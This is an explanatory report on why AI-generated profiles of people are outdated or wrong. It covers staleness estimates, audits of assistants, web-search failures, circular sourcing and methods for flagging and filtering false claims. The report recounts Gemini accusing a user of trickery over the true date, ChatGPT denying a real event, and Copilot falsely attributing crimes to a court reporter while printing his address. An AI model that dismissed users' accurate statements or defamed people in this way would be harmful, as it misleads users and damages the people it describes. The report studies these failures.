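Many test designers avoid facts that change because the answer key would go out of date. The stored-knowledge part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, includes only questions about fixed facts and questions that name a date. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether a profile is current.

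In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether models give outdated answers because they lack the newer fact or because they favor the older one. They collected 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. For each change, they compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names, first after a plain question ("Who is…?") and then after one that began with "As of" and a date.

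After the plain question, the models rated the old name as more likely in 53 to 54 percent of cases, barely above chance. Hossain and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the dated question made the new name reasonably likely, which were 28 percent of the total for the weakest model and 66 percent for the strongest. In 4.1 to 10.3 percent of these cases, the models had clearly learned the new name but still rated the old one as more likely. This is therefore a minor cause of error over the whole set, but it is most common for heads of state (6.6 to 23.5 percent), whom readers are most likely to look up.

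These four models are old by now, and the best evidence on current ones is about places. Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. Twenty models, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, had information about the reform, in the sense that they answered at least half the questions correctly when the question mentioned it.

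When the question gave no hint, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52 percent. Fable 5.1 usually gave the old province and then added that it had changed, so readers at least learn of the change. When the question included "as of" and a month after the reform, six models named only the new province in 100 percent of their answers.

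These rates probably overstate the problem for people. A question that contains an old address encourages an answer based on the old map, whereas "Write a short introduction to Nicola Sturgeon" doesn't mention any office. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers. But a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the new names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49 percent. Current models can have learned a newer fact and still state the older one, though how often they do this with office-holders isn't measured here.

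### Events that models deny

Some models even deny that a recent event happened, as ChatGPT did with the election of Pope Leo. In January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The version Wired used was trained on text that ended in September 2024. Perplexity's assistant also rejected the premise and suggested that it probably came from misinformation. Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Two days later ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, so its first answer was wrong partly because it hadn't searched.

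Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection the day before its release in November 2025. Its training text ended in 2024, and when he told it that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could look things up. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer who used the model to edit a newsletter says that its reasoning treated true reports about 2025 as a "purely fictional scenario".

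If a model's training text doesn't mention an event, the model has no record of it, but the event may still have happened. To allow for this, the model needs today's date and the approximate date when its training text ends. Some developers put today's date in the hidden instructions that precede every chat, but this helps less than one might expect.

van Adrichem and colleagues tested such an instruction on a small model that they had trained to use it. They tried 351 different years. When asked for the current year, the model repeated the one it had been told 94.6 percent of the time, but its choice of verb tense matched that year only 1.7 percent of the time. Of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5 27B did best, at 100 and 53 percent. A model may therefore state that it is 2026 and go on writing as if it were 2023. The experiment used single verbs, however, and didn't look at whether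 profiles suffer.

### How fast each part of a profile goes stale

*Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts people and things by whether knowledge about them will never change, is unlikely to change, is likely to change, or will certainly change, even in the short term. The same scale works for the fields of a profile, although the grades below are rough judgements.

| Field | Will it change? | What to watch for |
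|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, birth date | Never | Only corrections |
| Education | Unlikely | Late or honorary degrees |
| Marital status | Unlikely in a given year | Divorces often get less coverage than weddings |
| Employer | Likely | Moves between jobs that nobody reports |
| Political office, sports club | Likely, often on a known date | Elections, transfer windows, the end of a term |
| Age in years | Certainly, every year | The model's assumed date |
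| Alive or dead | Certainly, but only once | Deaths close to or after the cut-off |

Whether a person is still alive deserves particular care because a mistake is embarrassing. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large set of facts that researchers had extracted from GPT-4.1, which has a reported cut-off of 1 June 2024. Of the 232 death dates in 2024, fewer than 20 fell in June or later. Profiles from such a model will describe nearly everyone who died after the cut-off as living.

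*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines staleness as the probability that a fact is outdated when someone asks, given that it was true at the cut-off. For a simple estimate, suppose that a post changes hands *r* times a year on average, that the risk is the same at every moment, and that the model's knowledge is *t* years old. The chance that nothing has changed is exp(−*rt*), so

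staleness = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

If a quarter of such posts change hands each year and the knowledge is 18 months old, staleness is 1 − exp(−0.25 × 1.5), or about 31 percent. Nearly a third of the entries for current office-holders would be wrong, even if the model had learned every one of them perfectly. (The formula treats a quarter as an average of 0.25 changes per post, and some posts change twice. If exactly a quarter of the posts had a new holder each year, with the same risk for all, the result would be 1 − 0.75^1.5, or 35 percent.)

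| Changes per year | Knowledge 6 months old | 18 months old | 4.5 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 14% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 22% | 53% | 89% |

The six-month column roughly fits a model with a June 2026 cut-off, such as Claude Fable 5.1, that writes a profile in December 2026 without searching. The last column roughly matches the gap between Llama 3.1's stated and effective cut-offs. It would apply as soon as training ended if all the model's training data about these posts dated from its effective cut-off. That assumption is too pessimistic because the data also included newer pages.

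The assumption of a constant risk is weakest for politicians. A general election can replace a whole cabinet in a week, so a model whose training ended just before one will write far more outdated profiles than the formula predicts. If the training data includes the results, the profiles will be more accurate than predicted for a while. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also claims that in fast-moving fields half of all facts are outdated within six months. That implies that a fact changes about 1.4 times a year on average, which is plausible for a tennis ranking but much too fast for most public offices.

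### What a prompt can do

A prompt can bring out a newer fact that a model has learned but doesn't give by default, though it can't supply a change that wasn't in the training data. *Set the Clock* (2024) brought out newer facts by adding "as of year *y*, the answer is" to each question, along with a few examples. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, naming a date made the new office-holder the more likely answer in 61 to 81 percent of the cases where a model had learned the new name but gave the old one a higher probability.

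The position of the date in a prompt affects how often models give outdated answers. Phan and Nguyen put today's date into the hidden instructions of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and ten of them still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers. Putting "as of" and a month in the question instead cut GPT-6's rate of outdated answers by 74 percentage points. With that wording and reasoning switched on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These comparisons use one run on 80 addresses, and Phan and Nguyen planned them only after seeing earlier results, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

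A date can also cause errors. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, began to name a neighbouring province for places that the reform hadn't affected, and their accuracy on those places fell by 18 to 21 points. In a profile, the same tendency could lead a model to name a plausible successor as minister while the actual minister is still in office.

Another option is to ask for a date on each claim. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a test in which eight models had to add a start date to their answers to the *DyKnow* questions. Human checkers reviewed 1,000 responses and found that only 67 percent of the answers marked correct under the original scoring deserved that mark, compared with 98 percent with start dates. The dates made the answers easier to judge, but the test doesn't show that they made the answers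 more up to date.

An as-of date is harder for a model to give than a start date, because the model has to identify how recent its own information is. None of these tests checked whether models can do that for every claim in a profile, and a recent date attached to an old fact would make the profile more misleading. Asking for dated events is safer than asking for present circumstances. For example, "Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire in November 2022" will still be true after he leaves office, unlike "Brian Hood is mayor of Hepburn Shire."

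## Does web search fix the problem?

Web search removes most of the errors a model makes from memory but introduces others. In OpenAI's biography test of August 2025, browsing cut the share of wrong claims by 73 to 86 percent, depending on the model. The test probably overstates the benefit of search, because the model that judged the claims also used the web. If a profile listed a former office as current because of an outdated page, the judge could find the same page and accept the claim. The result is good evidence that models can copy facts from the web, but weaker evidence that those facts were right.

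Results are also less predictable in everyday products than in a test with browsing switched on. For each request, the assistant has to decide whether to search, which pages to read, which person they describe, and what to do if they contradict its stored knowledge.

### Where a search can fail

Sometimes the assistant doesn't search at all, as when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) give an idea of how much less reliable answers are without a search. In June 2026, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, they asked six models with web search enabled about voting rules in ten US states. Of the English answers, 71 percent were accurate and complete. Some answers cited nothing, probably because the model hadn't searched, and only a third of those were complete. Among uncited answers in Spanish, fewer than one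 in ten were. The lack of a search may not explain the whole gap, since the weaker models may have written most of the uncited answers.

A search can also return an old page. In the 2025 study of AI assistants by the BBC, DW and 20 other public broadcasters, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 as its source when it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

In the voting test, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a disputed signature on a postal ballot. No model did well on Arizona and the differences between models were small, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, the models' accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 percent, which they attribute to differences in the models' abilities. Comparing models can also help explain errors in a profile. If every assistant says a politician still holds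 an office they have left, the error probably comes from the pages the assistants all found or the text they were all trained on.

Answers leave out more when the request is broad. Utah asks postal voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to more general questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. A profile is an even broader request. An assistant may look up the person without looking up each office and date, so good results on short questions don't guarantee a good profile.

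Search also doesn't reliably separate people who share a name. The merged biographies that Chiang and Lee studied came from genuine Wikipedia passages, and the summary that attributed someone else's criminal convictions to Ashley MacIsaac appeared in Google's search results. A search for a name can return pages about everyone who has it. If one of them is much better known, pages about that person may crowd out pages about the others.

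The assistant can also find the right people but misstate what they did. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that, for an address in Wyoming, Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as opponents in the US Senate race. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

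### The court reporter Martin Bernklau

The best-known error of this kind concerns Martin Bernklau, a journalist from Tübingen in southern Germany who had covered the courts for years. In August 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would pick up his articles, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024).

Copilot attributed crimes to Martin Bernklau that all came from cases he had reported on. It described him as a 54-year-old who had been charged with child abuse and exploiting dependants, and who had confessed in court, ashamed and repentant. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on the widowed. The response included the comment that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family", along with his home address and telephone number.

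Copilot may have attached the reporter's name to a description of a defendant. German court reports often leave out the defendant's name and refer to, say, "a 54-year-old from the Calw district", so the reporter's byline may be the only full name on the page. Copilot's sentence reads like such a description with the byline inserted. This explanation is a guess, and outsiders can't tell whether Copilot made the connection from pages it had just fetched or from its training text. Either way, having written so many articles didn't protect him, because the documents containing his name were mostly about other people's crimes. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that the same confusion could affect lawyers and judges.

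Microsoft tried to remove the false claims, but they reportedly came back, according to the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau*. The company then used an output filter, a program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it, to stop Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all. Magnussen and Böhme call such filters a quick fix that leaves the cause in place. They also point out that readers and possible employers who use an assistant to look for a blocked journalist may not find his work.

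### When the page and the model disagree

An assistant can also find a correct page about the right person and still give the answer it learned in training. In May 2025, Copilot's answer to a question from the Dutch broadcaster NOS named Francis as the current pope and also gave 21 April as the date of his death. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis for both statements. Gemini's answer to Radio France that same month treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

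xAI's Grok made a similar error in 2026, when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked it whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said no, but attributed to Mamdani a remark about Britain that he had not made. After Full Fact published an article about it, Grok left out the remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

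In each case, most of the text from before the event would support the wrong answer, so stored knowledge is a likely cause. But a model that read the page carelessly could make the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, a tester can ask a question without search, ask it again with a page that gives a different answer, and count how often the model repeats its first answer. The tester then does the same with invented people, about whom the model has no stored knowledge. If the model reads those pages correctly but makes mistakes about the pope, its stored knowledge is causing them.

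A model that always relied on the page it found would get the pope right, but it would also repeat hoaxes. In Full Fact's trial, one Gemini model wrote that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about the mayor's policies, and it linked to fake news articles as evidence. To handle both cases, a model has to judge how recent and how trustworthy a page is.

Even when a claim is true, the page cited for it may not support it. In the broadcasters' study, which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions (EBU, 2025). For Gemini, the figure was 72 percent. When ChatGPT named Francis as pope in answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, one of its two citations was Wikipedia's article about Yle. The prompts may have made this worse, because they asked the assistants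 to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. An assistant that found nothing suitable there might have cited something anyway.

The number of citations is no guide to accuracy either. In the voting test, Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 2,648 sources and GPT-5.5 cited 867, but GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate.

### Audits of assistants

The broadcasters' study is the broadest of these audits. In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added editorial comment. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent.

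That 20 percent is a share of answers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.0 percent of claims that OpenAI found wrong for gpt-5-thinking with browsing. At that rate, an answer with 22 claims would also have about a 20 percent chance of containing an error. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the journalists counted only significant errors and asked about news, much of it disputed. Answers about plain facts about people had fewer problems than most. Excluding sourcing problems, 14 percent of the answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?" had a significant problem, compared with 40 percent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

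Outdated information was among the most common faults. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope about three weeks after Leo's election. ChatGPT also named Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO, and Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's justice minister, though all three had left those posts. In an earlier round the BBC ran alone, ChatGPT described a Hamas leader as active months after his death, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*.

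Quotations in a profile need particular care. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12 percent had significant errors in the quotation, and some quotations appeared to be invented.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025, though the comparison is rough. Accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. All the models tested are now old. The raters worked for publishers with an interest in how AI companies use their news, and they had to use their own judgement about which problems were significant.

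Several audits in 2026 dealt with the US midterm elections in November. In a survey described in Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026), 25 percent of US adults said they had used an AI chat program to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14 percent two weeks earlier. The survey's researchers treat both figures as approximate.

For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, using an address in every US county. In 48 percent of cases the chatbot did not name the congressional district. When it did, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so about 11 percent of all the guides covered the wrong contest. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest such errors, mainly because they usually left the district out. AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong district and wrote that the congressman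 Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although he had announced his retirement in January.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had agreements with Democracy Works, a supplier of official voting information, but their chatbots still made significant errors. Amazon found the cause of its Alexa assistant's errors and paused its voter guides.

In a study for a nonprofit, the Dewey Square Group asked chatbots practical questions about voting. Claude got one answer in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. ChatGPT's model also did better than Claude's in the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, but they asked each question only once and chose states whose rules had recently changed or were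 in dispute.

| Audit | Questions | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 news questions | Free consumer versions of four assistants | 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | Six models, five of them through developer access | 12% of English answers outdated or inaccurate |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | A voter guide for an address in every county | Six chatbots | Wrong congressional district in about 11% of guides |
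| Bot Mutiny on Dewey Square, October 2026 | Practical questions about voting | Seven products, including Google's AI Overviews | 13.9% of answers outdated or inaccurate |

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google puts above its ordinary search results, so people read them without choosing to ask a chatbot. The Dewey Square figure combines them with the other six products. A test by NPR and the company NewsGuard suggests that such summaries are less reliable than chatbots. Abu-Fadel (2026) explains in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the testers put 30 questions built on false foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly corrected the false claims,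 while the search engines' AI summaries did worse. Because the questions concerned propaganda, the test is only indirect evidence about summaries of people's lives.

### Do tests through developer access count?

Full Fact's main trial began in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its staff asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim, and they asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, most of which involved pictures and videos. Full Fact does not report how many answers it collected, so the error rate is unknown.

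Full Fact queried the models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build models into their own software. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that API access was unrepresentative. Google reported that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them.

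The objection is partly fair, because a consumer product can have different hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find Full Fact's articles online. The check therefore can't show what answers the website would have given on the day a false claim began to spread. The broadcasters also found many errors in free consumer versions, so developer access can't fully explain the problem.

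For someone who asks ChatGPT about a senator, tests of the consumer product are more relevant. A company that uses software to write thousands of profiles will probably use an API, so it will learn more from tests run through developer access.

Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes its first ten weeks. Staff asked leading models the same questions every day and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent. With search, both the retrieved pages and the wording can change from day to day, so even if one profile passes a check, the same request may not produce an accurate profile the next day.

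### When models cite other models

Language models wrote some of the pages that assistants find. This can lead to circular sourcing, in which one model writes a false claim on a web page, a search engine lists the page, and another model cites it as evidence. If somebody publishes the second model's answer, two pages contain the same error, and each looks like independent confirmation of the other.

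The Washington Post traced one such error to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT cited it and repeated the mistake for an address there. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the Post. He has since corrected the page.

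Another site, The Ballot Brief, uses AI tools to compile profiles of candidates, Tech Times UK reports. It was one of the chatbots' most-cited sources in the Post's test, although it contained errors. Its founder told the Post that it draws on official government sources.

Grokipedia could have the same effect on a larger scale. It is an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Grok model writes its entries. Its biographies look and read like encyclopedia articles, so readers and assistants cannot easily tell which claims someone has checked.

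Assistants' reliance on AI-written pages probably depends on what other sources are available. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 60 percent of the 9,757 citations in answers to ordinary voting questions were to government sites, and roughly 25 percent were to civic nonprofits. The remaining 15 percent or so is only a rough ceiling on the share of citations to AI-written pages, because a nonprofit can also publish text that a model wrote. But voting rules are an unusually favourable subject, since every state publishes its own. Most candidates for local office have no official biography, so an AI-written page may be one of the few sources an assistant finds.

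Circular sourcing can also hide the original error. Suppose an AI-written encyclopedia printed 1978, the wrong birth year that two models gave for Martin Monperrus, and an assistant with web search then copied it and linked to the encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's claim was a hallucination because nothing supported it, but the assistant's claim has a source. A checker who opens the link will find 1978 there, and can discover the error only by asking where the encyclopedia got it.

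## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal the errors?

A model's uncertainty can reveal some of its errors. A model that guesses a birth year will often guess a different one next time, so asking again can expose the guess without any outside source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. The check fails when the model repeats a wrong answer, as it tends to do when someone has taken or left office since its training text ended.

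### Asking again

SelfCheckGPT, a method published in 2023, checks a profile against other profiles that the same model writes, with some randomness, for the same request. It counts each sentence of the original as reliable if most of the other versions support it and as doubtful if few do.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 Wikipedia-style biographies written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in which people had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEmbed*, measured how closely the scores from several methods followed these human marks. The correlation was 0.74 for the better of two versions of SelfCheckGPT and 0.57 for the other. It was only 0.40 when GPT-4o graded the texts, and slightly negative when a large Llama model did. GPT-3's consistency was thus a better guide to its errors than grades from GPT-4o, a much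 stronger model.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on a set of biographies in 2024, deals with one claim at a time. The software turns "born in 1985" into the question "In what year was she born?", collects several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1985" and "She was born in 1985" count as one. If *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares of the answers that fall into the *k* groups,

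semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats.

| Ten answers to the question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same year | 0 |
| Nine for one year, one for another | 0.33 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

Entropy measures how much the answers to a question vary, so it doesn't identify the right one. In the third row, the entropy is 0.90 whichever of the three years the profile contains, although the year with six answers is the most likely to be right. Counting the answers that agree with the profile would distinguish a year given six times out of ten from one given only once. Counting how many rewritten biographies include a detail can make a true detail look doubtful if the model seldom mentions it. An honorary degree, for example, may appear in one version out of five, even if the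 model gives it correctly whenever someone asks.

The number of repetitions matters too. If a model gives the same wrong year nine times out of ten, five repetitions will all give that year 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and ten repetitions will do so 35 percent of the time.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Kalai and colleagues, who tested a safeguard that has the model answer each question twice. It reduced the number of errors, but also the number of correct answers. They used short factual questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on whole profiles.

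Older results also make these checks look more useful than they would be today, because errors used to be far more common. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. In a 30-claim profile with 42 percent of its claims false, it would raise about 12 flags, and about 85 percent of them would be correct. At the 3.7 percent error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking without browsing, the same check would raise about four flags, and three of them would be false alarms.

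### Questioning the draft and reading the activations

Chain-of-Verification, another method from 2023, has the model write a profile and then a list of questions that would test its claims, such as "Where did Martin Monperrus get his doctorate?" The model answers each question without seeing the draft, so that it can't copy the earlier answer, and then rewrites the profile to fit the new answers.

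Asking a model directly about a claim it wrote can correct the claim only if the model does better on the direct question than it did in the draft. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between "misaligned" text, which contradicts something the model has learned, and "fabricated" text, on a subject it has learned too little about. Self-questioning can repair misaligned text, but with fabricated text the second answer is another guess. A difference between the two guesses is a reason to delete the claim, but rewriting the profile to fit the second one may just replace one invention with another.

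Lee and colleagues try to tell the two apart by adding random noise to the numbers the model uses to represent the name in the request. They then measure how much this changes the model's predictions for each word it wrote. If the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, the noise should change its predictions a lot. In a pilot test with Llama 2 13B, the average change was 0.92 for correct text, 1.36 for misaligned text and 0.21 for fabricated text, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Unlike repeated sampling, this method could in principle catch an invention that the model repeats every time. However, the pilot used only 12 texts of each kind, and the fabricated ones were all about things that don't exist, which is an easier case than a real person with a few facts in the training text.

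Activation probes also use information from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Developers label each name and date in a set of texts as true or false, record the activations at those words, and train the probe to predict the labels. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues used probes to flag invented names and dates while a model was still writing. A probe adds very little computation because the model produces the activations anyway, whereas semantic entropy needs several extra answers for every claim. Probes probably benefit from the same kind of signal as the features for familiar and unfamiliar names.

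Probes need access to the model's internal numbers. Anyone can build one for an open model such as Llama, but only Anthropic can build one for Claude Fable 5.2, and only OpenAI can build one for GPT-6.2 Astra. Users of those two models can only use methods that work from the text the model writes.

### Deleting claims until an error level is met

All these methods score each claim but don't set the score below which a claim should be removed. Conformal filtering uses examples to set this cutoff, so that a chosen share of filtered profiles will contain no false claims. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for text written by language models.

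The procedure starts with *n* profiles in which someone has marked every claim true or false. For each profile, the software finds the highest score of any false claim, since keeping only the claims that score above it would leave only true ones. It sorts these *n* scores from lowest to highest. If α is the share of profiles allowed to contain an error after filtering, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The software then keeps only the claims in a new profile that score above the cutoff.

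Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine checked profiles, one from each, score 12, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52, 60, 71 and 88. For a target of 80 percent, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 71. For 90 percent, it is the ninth, 88. The filter would treat an imaginary profile as follows.

| Claim | Score | 80 percent target | 90 percent target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chemist | 97 | Keep | Keep |
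| Works at the University of Vienna | 90 | Keep | Keep |
| Born in Graz | 74 | Keep | Delete |
| Born in 1985 | 55 | Delete | Delete |
| Won a national prize in 2014 | 30 | Delete | Delete |

The filter deletes the birth year whether or not it is right. For a 95 percent target, the filter would need the tenth score, but there are only nine, so it would have to delete everything. A 95 percent target needs at least 19 checked profiles, and a 99 percent target needs at least 99.

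The method works because the new profile is equally likely to take any of the ten places when its own highest-scoring false claim joins the other nine. In eight of those places, that claim doesn't score above the cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

1 − α ≤ probability that all remaining claims are true ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Neither limit depends on how good the scores are. If the scores are useless, the filter still meets the target but deletes nearly everything, because an empty profile counts as free of errors.

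*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a 90 percent target is the probability that the whole filtered answer is factual, not the share of its claims that are factual (its factual precision). One profile in ten may still contain errors, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many errors it has.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on 50 requests for GPT-4 biographies from the FActScore set. They scored each claim by how many of five further biographies contained it, and used Google to check for themselves whether the claims were true. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25 percent to about 80 percent, and the filter kept about half the claims. It removed the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy's birth date, birthplace and three supposed nominations for a literary award from his profile, but kept his work for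 *The Globe and Mail*. For "John Estes", GPT-4 had described four men of that name, and the filter left only claims about the blues singer Sleepy John Estes, which were reliable but would not have helped a reader looking for the American football player.

Later tests on a larger set of biographies found much heavier losses. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the original filter with their own and with one from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies.

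| Filter | Claims kept, 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| Noh and colleagues | 43% | 25% | 13% |

At the 90 percent target, the best filter would keep seven or eight claims in a 30-claim profile, while the original would usually keep none. The original filter probably did much worse here than in its first test partly because of how the claims were labelled. Cherian and colleagues assembled over 8,000 biographies of this kind and had a language model check the claims against Wikipedia passages. The cutoff depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each profile, so one true claim wrongly labelled false can raise it. If the checker wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, about a quarter of 30-claim profiles will contain such a mistake.

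Noh and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by having three models estimate the probability that each claim is true. Their filter multiplies the probabilities, starting with the most certain claim, and stops when the product falls below a threshold. Cherian and colleagues had found their scores so weakly related to the truth that they let their filter leave up to three false claims in their main test on biographies.

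Losses may be smaller on newer models, whose profiles contain fewer errors. But their remaining errors may be harder to tell from true claims, which would raise the cutoff.

### Choosing among whole drafts

Deleting sentences can leave a profile that is accurate but hardly worth reading. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, June 2026) proposed rejecting whole drafts instead. In a test on 682 names from FActScore, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 biographies of each person, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each claim was true, assuming that the earlier ones were. The draft's score was the product of these estimates. Ten claims at 0.99 give a score of 0.90, but lowering one of them to 0.5 reduces the score to 0.46.

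The system discards drafts that score below a calibrated threshold, then randomly picks either one of the remaining drafts or a refusal. Before filtering, the refusal has a weight of 10 percent and each of the 20 drafts has a weight of 4.5 percent. If every draft passes, the system refuses one time in ten. If only two pass, the chance of a refusal is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.09), or 53 percent, and if none passes, the system always refuses.

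Emmenegger and colleagues prove that the probability that an output contains a false claim is at most α, averaged over the people and the drafts. The guarantee holds even if GPT-4o's estimates are inaccurate, but it has other conditions. The people in the calibration set must be exchangeable with the new person, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one, and the same model must write all the drafts independently. The labels must also be correct. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 labeled each biography by comparing it with the person's Wikipedia article, so the result depends on the accuracy of that comparison. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses from a fixed number of drafts. If the system keeps writing new drafts until one passes, the guarantee is only approximate, and it improves with the number of drafts used in calibration.

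The measured share of outputs without errors matched the target at every level. About 40 percent of the unfiltered biographies were already free of errors, so the lowest targets required no filtering. The system left drafts that passed intact, and at high targets it produced more claims per request than Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, even with refusals counted as zero claims. The biographies it produced were slightly more likely to contain an error than the filter's. When refusals counted as answers, a judge model rated the new system's output as less useful than the filter's, because the judge scored heavily cut biographies above refusals.

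Since a refusal counts as correct, the guarantee is weaker for someone who receives a profile. Suppose the target is 90 percent and the system refuses half of all requests. Out of 100 requests, it would write 50 profiles, and the guarantee would still allow errors in 10 of them, or one in five.

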